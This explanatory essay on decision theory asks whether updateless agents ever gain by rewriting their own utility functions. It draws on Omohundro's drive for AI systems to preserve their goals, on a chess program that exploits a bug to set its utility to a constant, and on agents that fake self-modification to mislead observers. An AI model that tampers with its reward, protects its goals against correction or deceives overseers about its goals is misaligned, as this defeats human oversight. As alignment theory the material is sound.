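# Whether updateless agents ever need to rewrite their own utility functions

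## What is an updateless agent, and what counts as rewriting its utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. Updateless decision theory is a young branch of the field that grew out of online discussions in 2009 and 2010. Its adherents hold that an agent should settle on a single plan covering every situation it might meet, before it learns which situation it is in. It should then carry out that plan even if what it has since learned makes the planned action look like a clear loss. Some agents can also change their own goals, as a program can when it has access to its own code. Whether an agent that already follows the best plan could ever gain by changing its goals depends on what "best" and "changing a goal" mean.

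A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent can seldom fully control the outcome, so it weights each number by the outcome's probability and adds the results to get an option's *expected utility*. An option with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 50. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, before it observes or computes anything. A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

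An *updating agent* revises its probabilities based on what it observes, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. Most textbook agents work this way. An *updateless agent* finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it, even after learning which row of the table it is in.

### Counterfactual mugging

In most everyday choices the two agents do the same thing. They part ways in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays it $100 if it would have handed over the $10 and nothing if it would have refused. The agent knows these rules. It now learns that the coin has landed heads, and Omega wants the $10. (The stakes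 are those of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, a paper on the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.)

Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Under the prior, the policy of paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the updateless agent pays. The updating agent has seen heads and gives tails a probability of zero. It refuses because it is now choosing between losing $10 and losing nothing. Both agents believe the coin landed heads, and they differ only in whether that belief changes the weights they use to judge the action.

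Omega need not be perfect for this to work. If its forecast is right with probability q, paying is worth 50q − 5 and refusing is worth 50(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55. The prior matters more, because a policy is only best relative to a particular prior. Suppose the agent might instead have met a different being, one who pays $100 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. In the discussion under the original puzzle, one reader raised this kind of case and called the second being "No-mega". Another reader calculated that, with stakes in the same ten-to-one ratio, paying Omega is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%.

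The puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which the stakes are $100 and $10,000 and Omega asks for payment if the coin lands tails. Someone who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would make paying Omega cheaper than refusing. But Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, and it will never see Omega again, so neither a contract nor a reputation gives it a reason to pay. Nesov left open whether paying is an example of winning. Some of his first readers thought it obviously was not, since the coin had landed and the larger prize was gone. The question about rewriting arises for an agent that does pay, whether or not paying is wise.

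In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) turned the idea into a procedure. He described the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent. For each output it could return, the agent works out how the world program would then run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. One branch of the world program runs the agent on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the agent gives the money. The other branch runs a predictor of the agent on the same input and adds $10,000 if the predicted answer is to give. The agent's output determines the payoff in both branches, so the agent counts both and never discards the branch it is not in.

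An updateless agent still uses evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability of red before each draw, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy by the prior is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is also what an updating agent would state. The updateless agent uses its observations to find its row in the table. The two agents act differently when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another.

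Dai produced two versions of the theory. UDT 1.0, the version of the 2009 post, takes the observation at hand and picks for it the single action with the highest expected utility by the prior. UDT 1.1, which he introduced in 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility by the prior and then follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the two side by side, in notation that comes to this:

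```
UDT 1.0:  on input X, return the output Y that maximises
          the sum over E of  M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT 1.1:  before any input, find the policy f that maximises
          the sum over E of  M(f, E) × U(E);
          on input X, return f(X)
```

Here E ranges over the possible histories of the world and U is the utility function. M is the probability that history E occurs if the agent answers X with Y or, in the second formula, if it follows policy f. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and admitted he did not know how to build one. The definition of an updateless agent above matches UDT 1.1 rather than UDT 1.0, because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate its choices across situations.

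### What counts as a rewrite

"The agent rewrites its utility function" can describe quite different acts. In the strict sense, which matters most for updateless agents, the agent does something now that makes its later self maximise a different function. The later self then plans and weighs risks using only the new function. If the old function counted dollars and the new one counts stamps, the later self will trade away every dollar for stamps and see nothing wrong in it.

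An agent can also build a successor with a different utility function and leave its own unchanged. The builder keeps its old goals and can supervise the successor, compete with it or switch it off. How much this differs from a rewrite depends on which agent makes the later decisions. Building a successor has the same effect as a rewrite if the successor takes over everything and the builder retires. If the builder carries on beside it, the act is closer to hiring an employee with different tastes. Demski and colleagues' definition of trust covers both rewriting and building a successor. An agent at one moment trusts another agent, or itself at another moment, if it would not prefer to modify that agent given the opportunity.

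An agent may also announce new goals, or go through the motions of acquiring them, while keeping its old utility function. *Understanding Trust* gives the example of a robot that modifies its own circuits with a soldering iron. Its formalism also includes a pretended version of that action, in which the robot handles the iron in a way no outside observer could tell from the real thing. Such a display changes what others believe about the agent without changing what it maximises. So if all the benefit of a rewrite comes from how it looks to others, and the agent can fake it, the agent has no reason to actually rewrite its function. It may not be able to fake a rewrite in front of someone who can read its code.

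Rewriting a utility function is one way to make a *commitment*, which is anything that binds an agent's later action, such as a contract, a stored rule or a changed goal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the strongest kind of commitment, often called binding, as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without making decisions. A later self with a rewritten utility function still makes decisions. If Omega makes an unforeseen offer, a stored rule such as "pay $10 on heads" doesn't cover it, but a later self that has come to value giving money to Omega will still choose a response, perhaps one its earlier self would have hated.

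In theory, though, there is little difference between the two, because rewriting a utility function can do whatever a stored rule can do. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 when it does not. An agent that maximises this function will follow the policy exactly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) present this construction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and conclude that any change in an agent's future policy can also come about through a change in its utility function, at least in the standard setting without further self-modification.

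Ordinary learning does not count as a rewrite. Someone who takes an umbrella on Monday and sunglasses on Tuesday has the same utility function on both days, and a policy with a row for each kind of weather. Everitt and colleagues draw the line in the same place for learning programs: a standard learning algorithm changes what it does in a given state as it gains experience, but it follows one policy throughout, because the policy already takes the whole history as its input. (An agent that is still finding out what it values is a harder case.)

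### Which function judges the rewrite

Any rewrite can look excellent if it is judged by the right utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug thatiets it change its utility function to the constant 1, whatever happens on the board, by typing a certain command instead of a move. The change is ideal by the new function, which gives every possible future the highest score, but bad by the old one, because the program's later self will have no reason to play well.

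An agent deciding whether to rewrite its utility function uses its current function to compare the future with the rewrite to the future without it. This follows from what it means to maximise a utility function, since an agent that scored its options by some other function would already be maximising that other function.

Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise Omohundro's 2008 argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. At each time step in their model, the agent picks an action and the utility function it will hold at the next step. If it picks its current function again, no rewrite has occurred. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and each later step is discounted by a further factor of γ, so the total discounted utility of any future is at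 most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

They compare three ways in which an agent might value a course of action:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the function it will hold by then. For this agent the chess bug is irresistible. If it sets its function to the constant 1 it reaches the ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) whatever it does in the world, so no other course of action can beat the rewrite.
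- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts its later actions as though its present policy would stay in force. It sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone. It has no wish to change its goals and may still wreck them by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, and foresees that the modified self will be the one that acts. It leaves the chess bug alone because it can see the lost games that would follow.

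By the main theorem, if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later modifies itself into will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. To prove this step by step, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to hand control to a policy that would do worse by the original function after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability in the model, so the handover lowers expected utility compared with keeping the initial policy. The handover is therefore not an optimal action, which contradicts the supposition.

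From these results, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its consequences and scores the future with its current utility function. The three designs cover only three of the four combinations of these properties, but the paper notes that the fourth, a hedonistic agent with foresight, also does best by rewriting itself, which supports the "only if". The "if" is less surprising, and the paper itself calls it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original function. It is less obvious that the theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. A realistic agent may well still modify itself in harmless ways, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves in the same way.

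The theorem does not settle the question for updateless agents. In the model, what the agent observes next depends on what has happened so far. This excludes counterfactual mugging, where Omega's payment on tails depends on an action the agent never took. In the worlds the model does cover, the best policy by the prior agrees with the best action after updating, so its agents never face the kind of problem updateless decision theory was designed to solve. The model also explicitly assumes that self-modification itself affects neither the agent's observations nor its utility. That assumption fails if someone inspects the agent's utility function and treats the agent better or worse for what they find.

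An updateless agent ranks whole policies, and it scores those that contain a rewrite by the same rule as the rest. Such a policy has a row such as "on seeing heads, adopt utility function *v*". The agent works out what would happen under the policy, including everything its rewritten self would go on to do, and scores the result by its original utility function *u* and its original prior *p*. In counterfactual mugging, simply paying is worth $45, and so is coming to like giving money to Omega and then paying, if the change itself costs nothing. When policies tie like this, the agent may rewrite itself but doesn't need to.

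An updateless agent needs to rewrite its utility function in a decision problem only if some policy that contains a rewrite has strictly higher expected utility, by the original *u* and *p*, than every policy that does not. The policies without a rewrite include those under which the agent keeps *u* and acts exactly as its rewritten self would have acted. The question is whether any decision problem meets this condition.

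## Why would an agent that updates want to rewrite its utility function?

An updating agent can gain from changing its goals when someone else is deciding how to treat it and can see what it would do later. For example, in a two-player game, an attacker moves first and either raids the agent or stays home. If raided, the agent can do nothing or hit back at some cost to itself. The middle column of the table shows the agent's scores after one possible change of goals, made before the game starts.

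| What happens | Agent, old function | Agent, with a revenge term | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raid | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Raid, agent sits still | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Raid, agent retaliates | 2 | 5 | −2 |

With its old utility function, the agent gets 4 after a raid if it sits still and 2 if it retaliates, so it sits still. The attacker can predict this, so it expects 3 from a raid and 0 from staying at home. It therefore raids, and the agent ends up with 4. The agent could announce in advance that it will retaliate, but the attacker knows that the agent will have no reason to keep its word once the raid has happened.

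Now suppose the agent can add a term to its utility function that gives it 3 extra points for retaliating. After a raid, the changed agent would get 4 for sitting still and 2 + 3 = 5 for retaliating, so it would retaliate. An attacker who sees the new term expects to lose 2 by raiding, and so doesn't raid. The agent then gets 10 even by its old function, because it never retaliates and never receives the extra points. Without the rewrite it would get 4, so it has reason to make the change by its old function.

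When a raid comes, the changed agent doesn't want to change back, because its old self would sit still and the changed agent prefers the 5. A mere announcement wouldn't stop the agent from wanting to go back on it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the rewrite, because their model excludes effects like the one here, where self-modification determines whether the agent sees a raid.

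### What the rewrite depends on

The revenge term has to be between 2 and 8. Retaliation lowers the agent's payoff by 2, so a smaller term wouldn't change what it does. With a term above 8, the changed agent would value a raid followed by revenge more than the 10 it gets for being left in peace, so it would start provoking raids in order to avenge them.

The attacker also has to know about the rewrite. If the agent rewrites itself in secret, the attacker raids as before, and the agent retaliates and ends up with 2 by its old function instead of 4. But the attacker doesn't need to be certain that the agent will retaliate. If it puts the probability of retaliation at r, it expects 3(1 − r) − 2r = 3 − 5r from a raid, so it stays at home when r is above 0.6. The rewrite can also be worth making even if it fails more often than it works. If the attacker still raids with probability e after the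 rewrite, the agent expects 10(1 − e) + 2e = 10 − 8e by its old function, which is more than 4 whenever e is below 0.75.

Pretending to have a revenge term would be better still if it deterred the attacker equally well. The agent would then expect 10 − 6e, because it could keep its 4 by not retaliating when the bluff failed. The agent has a reason to really change its utility function only if the real change is more convincing than the fake, by enough to make up for the worse result when a raid comes anyway.

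This also assumes that the attacker's goals stay fixed. Suppose the attacker rewrites its own function first, visibly adding 3 points to the value it places on a fight. An answered raid is now worth 1 to it, so it will raid whatever the agent does. The agent's best response is to leave its own function alone and accept a payoff of 4. If both sides rewrite their functions without seeing what the other has done, the attacker raids, the agent retaliates, and both do worse by their original functions than if neither had changed.

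### Omohundro's exceptions

The revenge term appears in the AI literature as an exception to the rule that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, printed 2008) sets out the rule and discusses some exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference lecture on the paper, describes three exceptions, which all arise because a system stores its utility function somewhere in the physical world.

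One reason is that a system may care about the stored function itself. Omohundro gives the example of a system whose utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function is zero. This system does best by overwriting the original function rather than protecting it. He thought the design was obscure and that anyone was unlikely to want it.

If the utility function takes up a lot of memory, the system may also gain by deleting parts that it expects never to use. When that expectation is right, the deletion doesn't affect its behavior, so this barely counts as a change of goals. Omohundro doubted that such cases would be common.

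Omohundro found the remaining case more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, a system may add a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retribution leaves the system worse off, and then reveal its preferences to the other side. The deterrence game above is an example. Omohundro added that the opponent must believe what the system reveals, which he granted "introduces additional complexities". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes this passage and then extends the idea to promises and cooperation.

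Changing its goals can make an agent safer to deal with as well as more dangerous to attack. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro suggested that criminal systems might agree to "rehabilitation", adding law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid incarceration. Here too, the change is justified under the old utility function, because a free system with somewhat altered goals may do more for its original goals than an imprisoned one that kept them intact.

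### Bridges, blushes and bargains

Economists had been working on the underlying problem for about fifty years by then. Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, built much of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the observation that people can gain by giving up options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, but not the book itself. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy can see that his troops can no longer retreat, and so may retreat instead.

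Burning the bridge changes the general's options but not his goals. Contracts and deposits usually work the same way. An agent with no bridge to burn and no court to enforce its contracts needs another way to commit itself, and one possibility is to change its own motives.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that in deterrence it doesn't always help to be fully rational and in control of oneself, or to be thought so. He illustrated this with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the police are afraid to arrest a bomb-maker because he carries explosives. The bomb-maker explains that the explosives alone wouldn't protect him, and that the police keep their distance because they believe he is the kind of man who would set them off.

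Schelling's account of Hungary in 1956 matches the arithmetic of the deterrence game. In his view, the West stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and *likely enough* to react militarily, that Hungary didn't seem worth the risk, not because the West thought the Soviet Union was stronger or expected to suffer more in a war. A probability of retaliation was enough to deter the West, just as the attacker in the game stays home once r passes 0.6.

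In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked what goals a selfish person would pick. In his model, tastes emerge according to how well they solve a class of market failures, whereas most economic theory takes tastes as given. These failures arise when people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. For example, a blush can expose a lie and badly embarrass the liar in the moment, but a known blusher has an advantage wherever trust is needed.

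An agent can gain by acquiring a conscience, as an example with invented payoffs shows. A lender can lend money to an agent or keep it. Without a loan, both get 0. If the agent borrows and repays, both gain 5. If it borrows and absconds, it gains 12 and the lender loses 8. A selfish agent would abscond, so it gets no loan. If the agent visibly acquires a sense of guilt that takes 8 points off absconding, it will prefer repaying, at 5, to absconding, at 4. The lender then makes the loan, and the agent gains 5 by its original utility function. When the time comes to repay, absconding still scores higher by that original function, at 12.

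Frank later proposed, in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, that human emotions play this role. According to Collins's summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt deters people from cheating even when they calculate that it would benefit them, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even if they lose more than they gain by doing so.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that emotional displays make threats believable. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews an online experiment in which one player proposed a split of a dollar and the other could accept it or destroy the whole pot. Before the offer, the second player sent a written demand and a short video of their face. When the demand was for 70%, proposers offered more on average if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When the demand was for 50%, which people often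 insist on anyway, the face made no difference. So anger seems to have made the less believable demand more credible, rather than simply intimidating people into paying.

But the second player was an actress with a preset message, so although the result suggests that people respond to a display of anger, it can't show that the display reveals a real change in motives. A study of smiles from the same review is more relevant to that question. Participants talked freely on camera before playing a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. Those who smiled more cooperated more often, whether or not their smiles had the muscle movement that marks a felt smile. However, their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return, and a commitment does little to benefit the person who makes it if the other side doesn't act on it.

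The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion without changing anyone's utility function. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself at each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and exploits or avoids the rest. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser if others can read dispositions fairly well, and that acting on this disposition is also rational.

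Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 3 and being exploited 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + p/2 − q/2 and a straightforward one expects 1 + q, so the constrained maximiser does better if recognition is accurate enough that p is more than three times q.

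Frank's person with a conscience keeps a promise because breaking it would feel bad, which makes keeping it the best act by the new utility function. Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps it with the old function intact, even though breaking it would score higher. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article on Frank's theory, argues that Frank must be read as endorsing a version of constrained maximisation. It also says that critics have devastated the concept. Game theorist Ken Binmore, a prominent critic, objected that if players can fix a disposition and display it before they choose, they are playing a different game from the one that posed the problem, and if they can't, a straightforward maximiser will still defect when the moment comes. This objection counts against Gauthier's claim that the later act is itself rational, but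 not against an agent that can literally edit its goals in view of others, because that agent really is playing the different game.

### Plans one will later want to break

Philosophers who study sequences of choices distinguish three ways to handle a plan that will look bad when the time comes to carry it out. In the deterrence game, that plan is "retaliate if raided". Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is the classic defence of the most demanding of the three.

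A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will stick to it. It plans to retaliate if raided, which would be worth 10 if the attacker believed it. The attacker foresees that the chooser won't follow through, so it raids. Retaliating is then worth 2 and not retaliating is worth 4, so the chooser abandons its plan.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and rules out any plan it wouldn't carry out. It knows it wouldn't retaliate after a raid, so it doesn't count retaliation among its options. It also gets 4, but it expected that payoff. Philosophers call it dynamically consistent because it adopts only plans that it will carry out.

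Yet the same sophisticated chooser would pay for a device that forced it to retaliate. With the device, it will carry out a plan to retaliate, so the attacker stays at home and the chooser gets 10 minus the price. At a price of 5, it is still one point better off than without the device, and it would pay anything below 6. The revenge term is one such device. So an agent that carries out every plan it makes can still have good reason to rewrite its utility function, because the rewrite lets it carry out plans it otherwise couldn't.

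A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan to retaliate and carries it out because it was the plan. If the attacker can tell that it is facing such an agent, the agent gets 10 and spends nothing on a commitment device. If the attacker raids anyway, the agent retaliates and gets 2, when not retaliating would have given it 4. McClennen defends resolute choice largely on the grounds that resolute agents do better by their own standards than sophisticated agents who must spend resources to bind themselves. It isn't always clear what resoluteness is, however. It may be a power to bind oneself by an act of will, which would make it a commitment device that uses no resources. Or the resolute agent may judge that retaliating is the better choice, given the plan it made. An updateless agent would also retaliate when the best policy requires it, but it doesn't need to have formed a plan beforehand. A resolute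 chooser who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed may have no plan to carry out.

### Would the agent choose its own way of choosing?

Dynamic consistency is therefore a weak test. Wei Dai has suggested a stronger one, *self-endorsement*, which an agent passes if it would keep its decision theory even when it could modify itself to use any other. Sophisticated choice seems to fail this test, because a sophisticated agent would turn itself into one that pays on heads before it learns how Omega's coin has landed.

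Richard Pettigrew (2023) uses a closely related idea that Brian Skyrms discussed in 1982. A decision theory is *self-recommending* if an agent who uses it to choose among decision theories may permissibly choose that same theory. The condition allows ties, so other theories may be equally good by that theory's standards. Whether sophisticated and resolute choice meet the condition is less settled than the Omega example suggests, partly because the answer for resolute choice depends on how one interprets resoluteness.

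The updating agent wants to rewrite its utility function only while it thinks the outcome that the rewrite would influence is still open. Once it has seen heads, it would refuse an offer to make it the kind of agent that pays Omega. Once the raid has happened, a revenge term would leave it 2 worse off. An agent that first encounters the problem after learning the outcome never wants the rewrite.

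Some writers consider a decision theory flawed if its followers would do better with a commitment device. A defender of sophisticated choice can reply that this begs the question, since people also do better with locks on their doors, and that doesn't show a flaw in their reasoning. But the comparison is a little generous to the sophisticated agent. A lock keeps out thieves, whereas the agent in the deterrence game gives something up to protect itself from a choice it would make later, with the same utility function and no mistake about the facts.

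## Why does an ideal updateless agent gain nothing by rewriting?

In the deterrence game, an updateless agent can get 10 without changing its utility function. Under its prior, the policy "retaliate if raided" is worth 10 and "sit still if raided" is worth 4, because the attacker predicts what the agent would do and raids only if it would sit still. So the agent adopts the policy of retaliating and follows it even if a raid comes anyway, without needing a revenge term.

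The same reasoning applies to any rewrite. Suppose the agent considers replacing its utility function U with another function U′. The new function affects the world only through what the agent goes on to do. What it would do under U′, across all the situations it might meet, is itself a policy. But the agent has already compared all the policies and picked the best one by U, so U′ can at most lead it to another policy that is equally good. If V is expected utility by the original function and the original prior, the argument is:

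```
V(adopt U′)  =  V(the policy a self with U′ would carry out)  ≤  V(best policy)
```

The inequality follows from the definition of "best", but the equality needs defending because it assumes that adopting U′ and then behaving in a certain way is worth exactly as much as behaving that way while keeping U.

An ideal updateless agent can already follow any policy, so rewriting its utility function adds nothing to its options. This argument doesn't apply to an updating agent, because a rewrite lets it carry out policies that it otherwise couldn't.

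An updateless agent also won't rewrite itself once it is raided, even though it then knows that becoming an agent that sits still would gain it 2. The attacker can predict the result of the policy "if raided, become an agent that sits still" as easily as it can predict plain sitting still, so the policy is worth 4 under the prior, and the agent rejects it. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting as measured by its prior, though it would gain as measured by what it knows after the raid.

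The dominance argument goes further than the usual case for goal preservation. A Gödel machine is a program designed to change its own code only after proving that the change is useful. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's conclusion that such a machine will rewrite its utility function only if it can first prove that the rewrite is useful by its present function. That condition still allows useful rewrites, such as the revenge term for an updating agent. If the dominance argument is right, no rewrite is strictly useful to an ideal updateless agent.

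### The proof for UDT 1.1

A property of an agent *tiles* if an agent with that property does not want to remove it from its later selves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on what they can prove. Their obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. This makes it hard for such an agent to approve a successor that relies on the same proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that any such agent tiles. The forum post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* still listed the lack of a tiling theorem as a gap in updateless decision theory. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues offered several tiling theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

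In their model, the agent receives an observation, which includes anything it remembers, and responds with an action. A *policy-point* is a pair of an observation and an action, such as "raid, retaliate". A policy is a set containing exactly one policy-point for each observation.

Each self-modifying action forces a list of policy-points into the agent's policy, whatever the policy contained before. Each also has a look-alike that leaves the agent unchanged, such as the robot pretending to solder.

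We can then construct the *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behavior without any self-modification. We replace the self-modifying action with its look-alike, and then overwrite the policy at every observation on the action's list with the response that the modification would have forced. If a forced response is itself self-modifying, we repeat the procedure until no modifications are left.

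In the deterrence game, suppose the agent has a morning to itself before the attacker decides. It can wait, rewire itself to retaliate if raided, or pretend to rewire itself. The attacker can predict what the agent would really do in a raid. There are six policies:

| In the morning | If raided | Effective policy | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Sit still | Unchanged | 4 |
| Wait | Retaliate | Unchanged | 10 |
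| Pretend | Sit still | Unchanged | 4 |
| Pretend | Retaliate | Unchanged | 10 |
| Rewire | Sit still | Pretend, then retaliate if raided | 10 |
| Rewire | Retaliate | Pretend, then retaliate if raided | 10 |

In the fifth row the original policy was to sit still, but the rewiring overrides it. Rewiring gains 6 for an agent that would otherwise sit still, but nothing for an agent that can choose among all six rows, because that agent can get 10 by waiting and being ready to retaliate.

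The values in the last two rows depend on an assumption that Demski and colleagues call *Policy Fairness*: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. The idea is that a fair problem rewards or punishes an agent for what it does and not for how it thinks. It would be fair to punish agents for walking east, since they could walk in another direction. It would be unfair to punish them for running on one kind of processor rather than another, or for having code in C++ rather than Python. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could simply punish agents for leaving themselves alone. (An attacker who inspects the agent's goals, and not just its likely behavior, can break Policy Fairness.)

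Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π that contains a self-modification, and work out its effective policy, eff(π).
2. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifications, there is nothing left to eliminate from it, and it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
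3. By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, which UDT 1.1 could have picked instead.

The proof doesn't depend on which prior or utility function the agent has. By its own standards, an agent with absurd beliefs has as little reason to modify itself as one with sensible beliefs. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be badly mistaken.

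The proof also uses only half of Policy Fairness, the claim that self-modifying policies are never better than their effective policies. It would still work if they were sometimes worse. If real rewiring uses slightly more electricity than pretending to rewire, the agent has a positive reason not to rewire.

### What the theorem leaves open

Without such a cost, the agent is indifferent. Policy Fairness makes the last two rows of the table as good as the second and fourth, so whether the agent rewires itself depends on how it breaks ties. It might even replace its utility function with one that rewards only following the chosen policy. This would be harmless for an ideal agent, because the policy already covers every possible observation, so the new function will never be needed for an unforeseen one. Still, Theorem 1 guarantees only that an updateless agent has no need to change its original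 utility function, not that it will keep it.

Everitt and colleagues also allow harmless changes, but by a looser standard. Their theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so the agent may modify itself into a policy that would act badly in situations that never come up. An updateless agent has to consider those situations too, because what it would do in them can affect its payoff. In the deterrence game, the raid never happens under the agent's best policy, yet what the agent would do in a raid makes a difference of 6 points.

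Theorem 1 is about changes to policy-points, so applying it to changes of utility function requires a further step. Everitt and colleagues take such a step in their own model. For their realistic agent, a new utility function matters only because it motivates different actions later, so they can treat adopting the function as switching to a policy that is optimal by that function. To do the same in the model of Demski and colleagues, we work out what a self with the new function would do at each later observation and list those responses as the policy-points that the rewrite forces.

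The list of responses has to be definite. With a revenge term of exactly 2, the rewritten agent would get 4 whether it sat still or retaliated, so we can't write down its response to a raid until we know how it breaks ties. The list also depends on whether the rewritten self is updateless and what prior it uses. Once those details are fixed, the theorem covers the rewrite as it does any other self-modification.

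The effective policy also has to exist, and Demski and colleagues assume that it always does and is unique. This assumption can fail. Suppose the agent performs one modification in the morning that forces it to retaliate and another at noon that forces it to sit still. If we eliminate the morning modification first, the resulting agent sits still, and if we eliminate the noon one first, it retaliates. In reality the later modification would prevail, but by design the model doesn't represent time, so whoever sets up the decision problem must rule out such conflicts. They must also rule out loops, in which two modifications keep reinstating each other and the elimination never finishes.

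The agent also cannot have every conceivable modification on its menu. A policy specifies what to choose from the menu in each situation, so there are always more policies than menu items. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by naming some policies and letting the agent switch only to those. Demski and colleagues start with a fixed set of actions and mark some of them as self-modifying. Neither restriction seems to matter much for an agent that can carry out the best policy without modifying itself.

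A more serious restriction is that modifications must be certain to work. Suppose a faulty rewiring makes the agent retaliate with probability 0.7 and do nothing otherwise. This deters the attacker, who does not raid when the probability of retaliation is above 0.6. But if raids still happen with probability e, the faulty rewiring is worth 10 − 7.4e, while certain retaliation is worth only 10 − 8e, because the faulty agent sometimes avoids the loss from retaliating. If the agent's policies cannot randomize, none of them can match this, so it has a reason to modify itself.

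Giving the agent a ten-sided die solves the problem. It can roll the die after a raid, treat the result as part of its observation, and retaliate on seven of the ten faces. If the attacker can't foresee the roll, the agent gets the same 10 − 7.4e without a rewrite. So the dominance argument works only if the agent's options without a rewrite include any useful randomness that the rewrite would bring.

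Demski and colleagues also criticize their first theorem because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another part to choose well. Real agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already proposed the *Vingean Principle*, which says that a theory of self-trust should allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do. UDT 1.0 fits this principle better because it works out its response to each observation separately, while uncertain about its other responses.

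### Why UDT 1.0 may want to change itself

A game with two buttons, one red and one green, shows what can go wrong. The agent presses one button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

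UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time, so it must estimate what it does on the other try. Let r be its probability that the other press is red, whatever it does on this one. Green is then worth 10(1 − r) and red is worth 5r, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. If r is above 2/3 on both tries, it presses red twice and collects $5. It was right to expect red on the other try, and it couldn't have done better by changing just one press, since a mixed pair pays nothing.

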